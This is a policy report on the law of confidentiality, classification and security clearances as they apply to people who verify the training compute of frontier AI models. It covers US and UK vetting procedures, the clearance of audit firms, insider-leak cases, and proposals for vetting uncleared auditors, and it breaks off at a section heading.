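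The exemption lets an agency withhold the log but does not by itself forbid release. That prohibition usually comes from the Trade Secrets Act. On-site inspection offers further protection, because a log that the inspector reads and leaves at the developer's office normally never becomes an agency record. The inspector's notes do become agency records, and the agency would have to review them if someone requested them.

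Agencies also have handling rules for sensitive material that isn't classified. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) created a single system for information that laws, regulations or government-wide policies require agencies to protect. The White House cited information involving proprietary business interests as one example of what agencies had been marking inconsistently. The system binds agency staff, and contractors whose agreements with an agency require them to follow it. Staff must mark and store the material properly, and can generally share it only for a lawful government purpose. This standard is looser than need-to-know and doesn't require a clearance.

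The rules for controlled unclassified information have a limit similar to the ownership-or-control test. They do not cover a log that a company created and keeps on its own computers, though they may cover the copy it gives to an agency. The agency cannot refuse a freedom-of-information request for that copy just because it is marked as controlled unclassified information, so it still needs an exemption.

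Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires confidentiality from the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. This would cover an outside expert whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. Everyone covered must protect trade secrets, source code and confidential business information, as well as public and national security interests. Article 78 has no criminal penalty of its own, so punishment depends on staff rules and other EU or national law.

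Article 78 also allows the authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and requires them to protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer could cite the limit on requests if the Commission demanded a full training configuration when the chip count and dates already proved that the run had passed 10^25 FLOP. The practice of asking for the least revealing evidence therefore has some legal force in Europe.

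### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) deals with frontier AI, classified work and government access, but it does not set secrecy rules for training runs. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.

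Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, and can let the government examine the model before it goes to other "trusted partners". The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

The order does not set up compute verification. It contains no FLOP threshold, grants no right to see run logs or cluster layouts, and does not require anyone to check a developer's statement about training. It also does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. A regulator that wanted compulsory compute checks would need authority from another source.

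The benchmark and the government's test results can be classified because the government produces them. The model still belongs to the developer, and lending it to the NSA for a month does not make its training records government property. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating developers may face more probing questions about architecture and training data. Their answers could help a compute verifier, but the order does not require officials to share them. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

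Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that developers may not know beforehand whether a model is covered, because the criteria are classified. By contrast, a developer can calculate whether a run will exceed a published FLOP threshold. The firm advises developers to read the confidentiality terms closely before taking part. That seems sensible, since the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. If an official leaked a model's details, the developer would have to rely on its agreement with the government or on another law.

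### The dispute over classifying training methods

None of these rules lets the government classify a training method that a company developed with its own money. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers whether Congress should change that by letting agencies classify AI research done outside government, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. Mark and Scher, who both work at organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, support the idea in principle but don't argue that it should take priority over other policies.

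One argument for keeping algorithmic advances secret is that dangerous models depend on algorithms as well as chips. On this view, chips are like fissile material and algorithmic advances are like nuclear science, which can reach terrorists or hostile states even if the hardware does not. Secrecy might also keep compute thresholds useful for longer, because fewer dangerous models exceed a given threshold as better algorithms spread.

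There is some historical evidence that keeping a technical finding secret can slow a rival. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld their finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Publishing the American finding might have corrected their mistake. But the secret lasted because the Germans had made an error, and a competent rival can often rediscover a training method by experiment.

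Classifying private research would probably amount to a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has spoken, which American courts presume is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Pentagon Papers were the government's own documents, so a ban on publishing private research would presumably be at least as hard to defend.

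The best precedent for blocking publication is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a district court stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. The judge had plain evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction from AI, and they thought courts might find the danger too speculative. The evidence about AI and cyberattacks has since become strong enough for the White House to order a classified benchmark, but the government would need more to show that publishing one training method would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

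The strength of a First Amendment objection depends on what the government wants to restrict. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. By that reasoning, training code would have much more protection than a checkpoint. They expect university research to have the strongest protection and commercial research possibly less. The Supreme Court has not settled how far software counts as speech.

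The president could rewrite the 2009 executive order, but such an order is a doubtful basis for controlling information that the government neither owns nor produced. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts expect clear authority from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. They also doubt that ordinary rulemaking could keep up with AI. A secrecy law is also awkward to enforce, because prosecuting someone for a leak can expose more of the secret in open court.

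Many researchers would object for other reasons. Science depends on people checking and building on each other's results, and since a 1985 presidential directive, US policy has been to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. AI companies and universities employ many foreign nationals, who could lose access to their own line of work. To find faults in models, safety researchers need to know how developers train them. Large developers already keep their most valuable methods secret, so much of the new burden would fall on universities and companies that publish.

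Classification would also make verification harder. An auditor can now read a training configuration under a nondisclosure agreement, but reading a classified one would require a clearance, an approved room and an official finding of need-to-know. These requirements might be justified if the method were dangerous, but they would leave far fewer people able to check the developer's figures.

The table gives the position under present law. Export controls may separately restrict who can see any of these items.

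| Information | Governing rule | Is a clearance required? |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster layout or run log that the developer made for itself and still holds | Trade-secret law and the developer's contract with the verifier | No |
| Unclassified copy of that record held by a federal agency | Trade Secrets Act, the fourth freedom-of-information exemption and the rules on controlled unclassified information | No |
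| Copy held by the European Commission or an expert it appoints | Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Not under Article 78 |
| Record that a company produced for the US government | Executive Order 13526, if an official classifies it | Yes, once classified |
| Government assessment of a model, or an inspector's working papers | Executive Order 13526 if an official classifies them, otherwise the rules for unclassified agency records | Yes, once classified |
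| Classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | Executive Order 13526 | Yes |
| Restricted Data found in training data | Atomic Energy Act | Yes |
| Invention in a patent application under a secrecy order | Invention secrecy law and the terms of the order | Only if the order covers classified data, but disclosure may need a permit |
| Training method that a company developed privately | Trade-secret law; classification would probably need a new Act of Congress | No |

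## Clearing government inspectors and private audit firms

Most training records are unclassified, so a verifier can usually read them without a clearance. But an inspector may also need intelligence about who is trying to break into a data centre, or the government's classified assessment of the model she is checking. She needs a clearance to see either, and if a private firm does this part of the work, the firm needs one too. The inspector and the firm would both go through the procedures the government designed for defence and intelligence work.

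### How an inspector gets a clearance

Suppose the Commerce Department hires a former data-centre engineer as a compute inspector. The department has to sponsor her for a clearance, because she can't apply on her own. It must first establish that her work requires classified information, in this case intelligence reports on attempts to steal model weights.

Officials then decide how much harm someone in her job could do, which determines how deeply investigators look into her past. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a moderate-risk position calls for the investigation used for Confidential and Secret access, and a high-risk position for the deeper one used for Top Secret.

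The engineer fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record, and gives her fingerprints. Mistakes delay the process. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the officials who oversee federal vetting, gives a rejection rate of 2.9% for cases between April and June 2026, with each rejection taking 12.5 days on average to resolve.

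The applicant's investigators will probably come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency that carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. They compare the applicant's answers with official records and may interview the applicant and people who know them. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

An adjudicator then decides whether she is an acceptable risk, using the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, and officials usually call the document SEAD 4. Its 13 guidelines cover:

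- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, sexual behaviour and criminal conduct
- money, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

The adjudicator has to consider the whole person, weighing how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether it is likely to recur. But one serious concern can be enough to refuse a clearance, and the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

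Suppose the engineer's brother works for a chip company in Taiwan. That doesn't disqualify her, but the adjudicator asks whether someone could use the relationship to pressure or persuade her, and considers the country, the brother's job and her own ties to the United States. Many people who understand large AI clusters have studied or worked abroad, so foreign ties will probably come up often. Concealing her brother would hurt her application more than the relationship itself, because deliberate false answers count heavily against an applicant.

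The engineer may get temporary access before the investigation ends if nothing adverse has turned up. For contractors, this access normally lasts no more than a year, and a temporary Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, the nuclear category. Agencies can also make a "preliminary determination" that lets someone start work without classified access. In the spring of 2026, these determinations took about 24 days for high-risk positions. Since run logs are unclassified, she could start checking chip counts and utilisation months before she can read the intelligence reports.

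Before seeing anything classified, an inspector or auditor attends a security briefing and signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government. She then enters continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records for new problems. This has largely replaced reinvestigating people every few years. DCSA (2026) ended routine reinvestigations for contractor staff in May, though they must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

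### Processing times and the backlog

Contractors wait more than six months on average for a clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, published DCSA's figures for new contractor cases in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

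If a contractor applied for an auditor's Secret clearance on the first day of a 90-day training run, the clearance would typically come through more than three months after the run ended. A regulator that expects to need cleared verifiers therefore has to choose them well before it knows which run they will check.

Official figures for the whole government are lower, but they leave out the slowest tenth of cases and so are not comparable with the contractor averages. The Performance Accountability Council projected 82 days for moderate-risk positions and 146 for high-risk ones in the same spring quarter, against targets of 40 and 75.

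The size of the backlog is less clear. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives about 121,000 pending DCSA investigations for April to June 2026, up from 101,000 in the previous quarter. Its companion document, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), gives more than 152,000, up from a low of 98,000 in January. Both show that the backlog grew, but neither reconciles the figures. The backlog grew partly because continuous vetting alerts that needed investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter.

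All of these numbers warrant caution. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024. *Personnel Security Clearances* (GAO, 2025) found that 86% of the timeliness statistics analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Much of the data that officials gave Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials have since corrected the main calculation error. GAO also found that initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between fiscal 2022 and 2025, so the improvement is recent.

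It is quickest to hire someone who already has a clearance. Moving a cleared person between organisations inside the Defense Department takes about two days. But it is difficult to find one who can also read a scheduler log and judge whether 40% utilisation is plausible.

### The four main UK levels

An inspector in Britain would also need a sponsor, and United Kingdom Security Vetting would handle the formal clearances. The residence periods in the table are the usual expectation, but departments can relax them.

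| Level | What it is for | Main checks | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Ordinary government work, with occasional access to SECRET material | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work near public figures at risk, at certain sensitive sites, or with information useful to terrorists | BPSS, security questionnaire, criminal and MI5 records | 3 years |
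| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET, and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | CTC checks and a credit check | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET | SC checks, detailed review of finances, interviews with the applicant and referees | 10 years |

The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) is a pre-employment check, not a formal clearance. The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is the most relevant level for compute verification because it can depend on where someone works, whether or not the documents there are classified. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, so a department might be able to justify a CTC for someone who inspects them, though the designation doesn't itself require one.

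### How an audit firm gets a clearance

A private auditor with a personal clearance can't take classified work into her firm's office unless the firm is also cleared. Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations calls a facility clearance an "entity eligibility determination", and eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out the conditions for getting one.

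A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor a private audit firm for a clearance, because the firm can't apply for itself. The firm must need classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government. Sponsorship can start while the firm is still bidding for a contract, if the bid requires access to classified information. The firm must also be organised under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing.

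The firm's senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for detecting insider threats must all hold personal clearances. The last two must be US citizens. A vetting problem with any one of the three can therefore hold up a small firm, even if that person never looks at a run log. Ordinary auditors can go through vetting at the same time as the firm, but they can't see anything classified until the government has approved both them and the firm. To store classified papers, the firm needs separate approval for its premises.

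DCSA does not publish a standard processing time for firms. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide by Jones on a recruitment blog, reports that the agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returned 67% as incomplete. Since managers need their own clearances, a firm that has none will probably wait at least as long as an individual, unless it gets interim approval.

### Foreign owners, lenders and clients

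The government must also decide whether a firm is under foreign ownership, control or influence. The firm fills out a standard form about its owners, directors, debts and foreign income. Officials ask whether a foreign interest could use its power over the firm to get access to classified information or disrupt classified work. They also consider the relevant foreign government's record of spying on the United States.

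Suppose a Norwegian fund buys 20% of a San Francisco audit firm and gets the right to appoint a director. The firm could probably keep its clearance under a "security control agreement", which requires at least one cleared American outsider on the board. If the fund had no right to a board seat, a board resolution denying it access to classified information might be enough.

If the fund bought 60%, the firm would need stronger protection. Under a "special security agreement", the fund could be represented on the board but not hold a majority. For Top Secret and some other categories, officials might also have to find that giving the firm access was in the national interest. Alternatively, the fund could hand its votes to cleared American trustees or proxies, keeping the profits but giving up most of its control over the firm.

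Foreign income can matter as well as foreign shareholdings. An audit firm that earned most of its fees from foreign developers might have to find other clients or put its classified work in a separate unit. But the review covers only foreign influence, so a firm that got 90% of its income from one American developer could pass easily, even though a regulator would have good reason to doubt its independence.

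The Pentagon has proposed extending this review to companies that do only unclassified work. The May 2026 proposal covers defence contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, whether or not the company needs a facility clearance, according to *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) by the law firm Covington. The Pentagon estimates that the rule would apply to nearly 40,000 companies. Covington expected a final version later in the year.

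The proposal is a useful precedent because it treats a firm's ownership separately from whether its work is classified. However, it would directly cover few AI auditors. A developer that hires its own auditor isn't awarding a defence contract, and commercial services are exempt unless a senior official decides that a contract poses a risk. Many audits would also cost far less than $5 million.

### When an audit supplies no classified need

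Suppose a developer hires an audit firm to check its reported training compute of 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm will read only unclassified company records, so it doesn't need access to classified information, and nobody can properly sponsor it for a facility clearance.

The firm can't clear staff in case they are needed later, because the rules require contractors to keep clearance requests to a minimum and forbid building "a cache of cleared employees". The government can also end a firm's clearance when the firm no longer needs classified access, so an old defence contract won't keep an audit business cleared indefinitely.

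Some developers may be cleared contractors, which could sponsor an audit firm for a clearance. But the firm would still have to need classified information to meet a government requirement, and checking commercial logs doesn't create that need. An auditor would also be in an uncomfortable position if its clearance depended on the company it was auditing.

A regulator could instead hire the firm directly for work that requires classified information, such as comparing a developer's declared clusters with intelligence about their location and size. The regulator could then sponsor the firm for a clearance. If the task is narrow, the regulator can request a limited clearance that covers a single contract, but it must explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk. This method uses existing law and could produce a team that sees both the developer's declarations and the intelligence.

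The drawback is that the auditor becomes a government contractor. It has to win the contract, wait for its clearances and satisfy the agency that pays it. A developer might reasonably be less willing to share its architecture with a firm that also works for the intelligence services. The agency must also have a real classified task for the auditor, because inventing one to get the auditor vetted would defeat the purpose of the rule.

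An agency can also borrow individual specialists. Consultants who work directly for an agency fall outside the facility-clearance system, and the agency clears them under its own procedures, so an uncleared audit firm could release an engineer for six months. This is probably the most practical choice when the government needs two or three people with rare skills.

Audit firm staff on loan to the government can't take classified findings back to their firm, so the firm can't rely on those findings in its own audit report. Conflict-of-interest law also generally bars a temporary federal employee who is still on an audit firm's payroll from working on a matter that affects the firm's finances, which could rule out work involving the firm's own clients. These loans also take skilled people away from a private audit market that has few of them.

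SEAD 4 offers a partial solution because it also covers "sensitive positions", whose holders could seriously damage national security even if they see nothing classified. An agency could argue that someone with access to checkpoints from several developers holds such a position. That person would then face the same investigation and 13 guidelines. But the position must be within an agency or support one, so the definition would be hard to apply to an auditor hired by a developer.

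Congress could require vetting for anyone who handles specified AI records, classified or not. The law could cover auditors hired by developers and set its own standards for foreign ownership. But it would add to a backlog of more than 100,000 cases and give the executive branch a say in who may audit AI companies. Vetting by the companies themselves avoids both problems, but companies have much less access to government records.

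### Whether public bodies should do the most sensitive checks

Clearing a private firm is awkward, so it may seem simpler to leave the most sensitive checks to the government. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues recommend something close to this in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), after comparing nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. For each industry, they compared how much of the auditing public bodies do with conditions such as the uncertainty and severity of the risks, the cost of verifying a claim and the sensitivity of the information.

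The paper proposes that a regulator choose an auditor in three steps. The regulator first asks whether the audit is critical, meaning that it involves high risk, high uncertainty, high checking costs or highly sensitive information. It then asks who has the necessary skills and capacity, or could build them efficiently. Finally, it picks the auditor whose strengths suit the audit. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation safety scored as critical, and public bodies are heavily involved in both. Radio devices and company accounts carry lower risks and require many audits, so private auditors do most of the auditing.

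Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take a direct part in tests that involve looking inside a model and concern critical risks. Private firms under public supervision would handle governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmark tests. They estimate that a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing.

The case for government auditors is weaker if it rests on secrecy alone. The appendices of the longer version, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), rate each regime separately. The average below runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and covers all the factors, not just information sensitivity.

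| Regime | Information sensitivity | Average of all factors |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | High | 2.66 |
| Aviation | High | 2.43 |
| Medical software | Low | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Medium | 2.00 |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | High | 1.86 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | High | 1.86 |
| Securities ratings | Medium | 1.50 |
| Company accounts | Medium | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | High | 1.43 |

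Sensitivity does not predict whether government or private bodies assess radio devices and medical software. Private bodies do most of the auditing of radio devices, which are rated high for sensitivity, while the Food and Drug Administration is directly involved in assessing medical software, which is rated low. The rating is also rough, because it depends on the strictest handling rules that apply. Radio devices are rated high because of export controls, not because the information is classified.

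Nine cases are too few to settle the question. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the regimes worked or show what caused them to take their present form. They rate the sensitivity of AI audits from low to high, depending on the audit.

Defenders of private auditing can also point out that many cleared contractors already do secret work. About 984,000 of DCSA's enrolments in continuous vetting come from industry, roughly a quarter of the total. Stein and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they write in a table that outside auditors' access "depends on security clearance". They also found that in several regimes, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, private auditors took over more of the work as public bodies learned enough to write standard rules.

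The better arguments for public inspectors are independence and legal power. The developer doesn't choose or pay the inspectors, who are bound by the Trade Secrets Act. These advantages matter even for unclassified run logs, but most of all when a verifier has to replay part of a training run from a checkpoint, because a leak could be disastrous and a suspicious developer may resist. Checking chip counts and average utilisation is more routine, and a private firm could do it under public supervision once a regulator had written a standard method.

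### What clearances fail to prevent

Some of the worst leaks in American history came from people who had passed these checks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed two polygraph tests during that time. Edward Snowden was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he copied National Security Agency files and gave them to journalists in 2013. Ames worked for the government and Snowden for a private company, so these cases don't show that either kind of employer is safer.

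Jack Teixeira's case is closer to the risks of compute verification. Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord. He maintained systems that held intelligence, and he used that access to read reports unrelated to his work. Air Force investigators found that supervisors had noticed him doing this and failed to report it properly. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024. In an AI audit, a technician who maintains the server could pose the same risk as an analyst who reads the logs.

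Harold Martin, another contractor, took secret material home for about 20 years while holding clearances at a series of companies. Investigators seized roughly 50 terabytes of data from him, about 25 times the size of the checkpoint in the earlier example, though not all of it was classified. An auditor's clearance would not stop them from copying a checkpoint, just as Martin's did not stop him from taking files home.

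These cases are weak evidence of how often clearances fail. DCSA's figures imply that about four million people are in continuous vetting, and nobody can count the spies the checks deterred or excluded. The cases do show that judging someone trustworthy is a poor substitute for controlling what they can open and copy.

Clearances also don't address some of the risks that developers fear most. The 13 guidelines cover substantial financial interests in foreign businesses, but none specifically covers an auditor who owns shares in a rival American developer or hopes to work for one. Restrictions on employment and shareholdings address these problems better than a deeper background check would.

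### Refusal, withdrawal and appeal

If an adjudicator plans to deny a government inspector a clearance, the inspector's agency must normally explain why, as far as national security permits. It must also let her see the documents it relied on, within similar limits, and give her a chance to reply. She can then appeal to a panel of senior officials. An agency head can withhold any part of this process that would expose secrets.

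Contractors have more formal rights under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). An auditor at a cleared firm receives a statement of reasons, answers it in writing and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where she can bring a lawyer and question witnesses. The losing side can appeal to a board that checks the judge's decision for errors. But the auditor can't appeal if officials withdraw only her temporary access, because the rules don't treat that as a refusal. Officials could therefore remove her from an audit early, before she had any chance to contest it.

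Courts largely defer to these decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review matters such as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the refusal itself was right. The Court added that nobody has a right to a clearance.

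*Egan* left some room for constitutional claims, for example that officials denied someone a clearance to punish her for her opinions. Lower courts disagree about how far judges can go in hearing such claims. Congress could also authorize fuller review, since the Court ruled as it did partly because no statute clearly allowed it.

This became a practical problem for private firms in April 2025, when President Trump signed a memorandum revoking the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had publicly rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. Krebs was working at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, and the memorandum also suspended his colleagues' clearances pending a review. It did not accuse the colleagues of mishandling anything. Krebs resigned within days. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it expected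 no material effect on its business.

An audit firm could suffer much more. If all of its verifiers needed clearances to do their jobs, a president could halt its work by suspending them, and a developer with connections in the White House might ask for this. Even if no clearances were ever suspended, the threat might make the firm hesitate to hire someone who had criticised the administration, or to publish a finding that embarrassed it.

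Firms that lose clearances may have some protection in court. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down an order against the law firm Perkins Coie that included a suspension of its lawyers' clearances, ruling that the president had unlawfully retaliated against the firm. The government appealed. But an auditor with a deadline can't wait a year for a ruling, and a judge may be less willing to intervene when officials give an ordinary security reason.

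A regulator can limit this danger by requiring clearances only for tasks that involve classified information. In the example of the 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP run, people whose jobs do not depend on a clearance would then handle the chip counts, the logs and the arithmetic. If Congress writes a vetting law for AI verifiers, it could also require the agency to give an individual reason for each suspension and to allow a quick appeal to someone outside the agency.

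## Vetting auditors who hold no clearance

Most people who check a developer's compute will have no clearance, because they read only unclassified records and nobody can sponsor them for a clearance. The developer will still want to know who they are before it gives them access to its logs. American law appears to set no vetting standard for them, so the developer, the audit firm or a future regulator must decide how to vet them. The best available templates are proposals for vetting developers' own employees, and parts of these suit outside auditors poorly.

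### The threats that vetting has to meet

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with unlawful interception, not espionage, over a recording device hidden in a conference room. Officials describe this as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises a Justice Department press release, says staff found the recorder around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room used by executives. Prosecutors say the engineer, who is presumed innocent, had no authority to enter the room, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet.

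The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, so any check the company made when it hired him was more than a year old. If the allegations are true, the case supports repeating checks and controlling which rooms people can enter. It is weaker evidence for deeper initial vetting, since nobody has shown that a longer questionnaire would have stopped him. An auditor who spends two weeks on site, in rooms where engineers explain their logs, would have similar opportunities.

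In the filing for its stock-market listing, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, Anthropic says that people have sought jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to do so. It also warns that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join. An identity check can catch an impostor, but it can't prevent an honest auditor from being blackmailed later.

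The large developers have hired people who know these methods. Constantin, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security, and that Anthropic has hired from the intelligence services for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. A small audit firm is unlikely to have anyone comparable, so the developer may be better at investigating the firm's staff than the firm is. Having the developer vet its own auditors could improve security but make the audit less independent.

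### Three levels of checking

Ordinary commercial background checks usually cover only criminal records and past jobs. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that such checks can't show whether someone is open to blackmail or in touch with a foreign intelligence service. They suggest borrowing parts of the government's process for employees and contractors without issuing a formal clearance. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers, a conflict the paper discloses. The experts consulted for the paper ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their ten most important priorities.

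*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, proposes matching the depth of the check to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who test unreleased models would face a review of their foreign ties, and the few who could move model weights, something close to a clearance investigation. The same idea works for compute verification, where the records divide fairly naturally into three groups.

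| What the auditor could open | Checks before access | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, such as chip counts, dates and average utilisation | Identity, past jobs, sanctions lists, conflicts of interest | New list search for each audit |
| Scheduler logs, cluster layouts, training configurations | The same, plus a questionnaire and review of foreign contacts and finances | Annual review and a duty to report changes |
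| Checkpoints and other weights-adjacent data, or the systems that hold them | The same, plus interviews with the auditor and referees | Continuous record checks and monitoring of activity on the developer's systems |

For **readers of summaries**, someone should compare the auditor's passport with her face in person and confirm her past jobs using contact details that she didn't supply. A video call is not enough, because Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Anyone can search the US government's public sanctions and export lists in minutes, but they contain only names that officials have already decided to publish. The State Department did not sanction Linwei Ding's company until nine months after his conviction, so an earlier search would probably not have flagged someone who had worked there.

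For **readers of logs and configurations**, Just Security borrows the "substantive contacts" test from US arms-export rules. These contacts include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. Nationality alone doesn't decide the outcome. Suppose one auditor phones her mother in Shenzhen every week and reports the calls, while another leaves out consulting fees from a Shenzhen chip company. The reviewer would ask the first whether anyone has tried to use the relationship, and would probably clear her. The second has hidden a financial tie, which is a much stronger reason to deny him access to the logs. The financial review checks for debts that might tempt someone to sell information, and for unexplained income.

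The most detailed private vetting scheme for **anyone who could access model weights** is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. SL5 (Security Level 5) means protection that could plausibly defeat the most capable foreign intelligence services. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would have each developer assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company would check the answers against sources that private firms can lawfully use. The two highest levels would add interviews with the applicant and with referees.

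Under the draft standard, companies repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. They also repeat it when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring finds a problem. Between screenings, a private firm can buy alerts about new arrests or court judgments but not alerts from intelligence files, so private vetting is weakest for the people who could do the most damage.

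Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough against a determined state. The group apparently updated the draft on 4 June 2026, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026). The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* seems to contain the newer wording, which, like the earlier version, is not binding. It offers two routes for vetting people with unescorted access to weights. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides, though this might need new legislation. The other is the private system of five levels, which companies could use immediately.

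An audit firm should assign people to vetting groups based on what they could access, regardless of their assignment, so a server technician may belong in the highest group. The firm can keep that group small by requesting the least revealing records first.

### Rules written for employees

Just Security's article is about foreign staff at AI companies, and the SL5 levels apply to positions inside a developer. The SL5 access rules treat outside firms mainly as visitors. Only people at the highest level may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort from someone at that level, who logs the visitor's activity.

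A developer would most naturally treat an outside auditor as a vendor and escort her. An escorted auditor who can't copy anything may not need the most thorough background check. But the escort works for the company under audit. He can see which records the auditor returns to, and the developer would learn from his log what she suspects. The contract could limit the escort to stopping her from copying material or wandering, and keep his log sealed unless there is a security incident.

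The draft SL5 rules on outside work also need changing for auditors. From the third level up, employees accept restrictions on second jobs and must report foreign contacts. An audit firm normally has several clients, and a rule against outside work would leave it with only one, making it less independent. It makes more sense to stop auditors from holding shares in any developer or moving straight from one developer's checkpoints to a rival's. At the highest level, the draft adds restrictions after employment ends. California voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job, so a developer there would have to rely mainly on secrecy obligations and limits in the audit contract.

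Monitoring raises a similar problem. The draft standard expects security, legal and personnel departments to share what they know about an employee. A developer has no personnel file on an outside auditor and shouldn't be able to search her laptop, which may hold other clients' secrets. The developer can monitor the machines on which she reads its records. Her own firm would do the rest of the monitoring, and would have to tell the developer promptly if it suspended her access, though not necessarily why.

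An auditor who works for four developers might also have to give each of them details of her debts, relatives and travel. A single vetting body could instead check her once and give each developer only the result. A regulator could try to make this shared vetting a condition of the licence for verification organisations under the FRONTIER Act, although the bill does not mention it.

### What the law allows a private firm to ask

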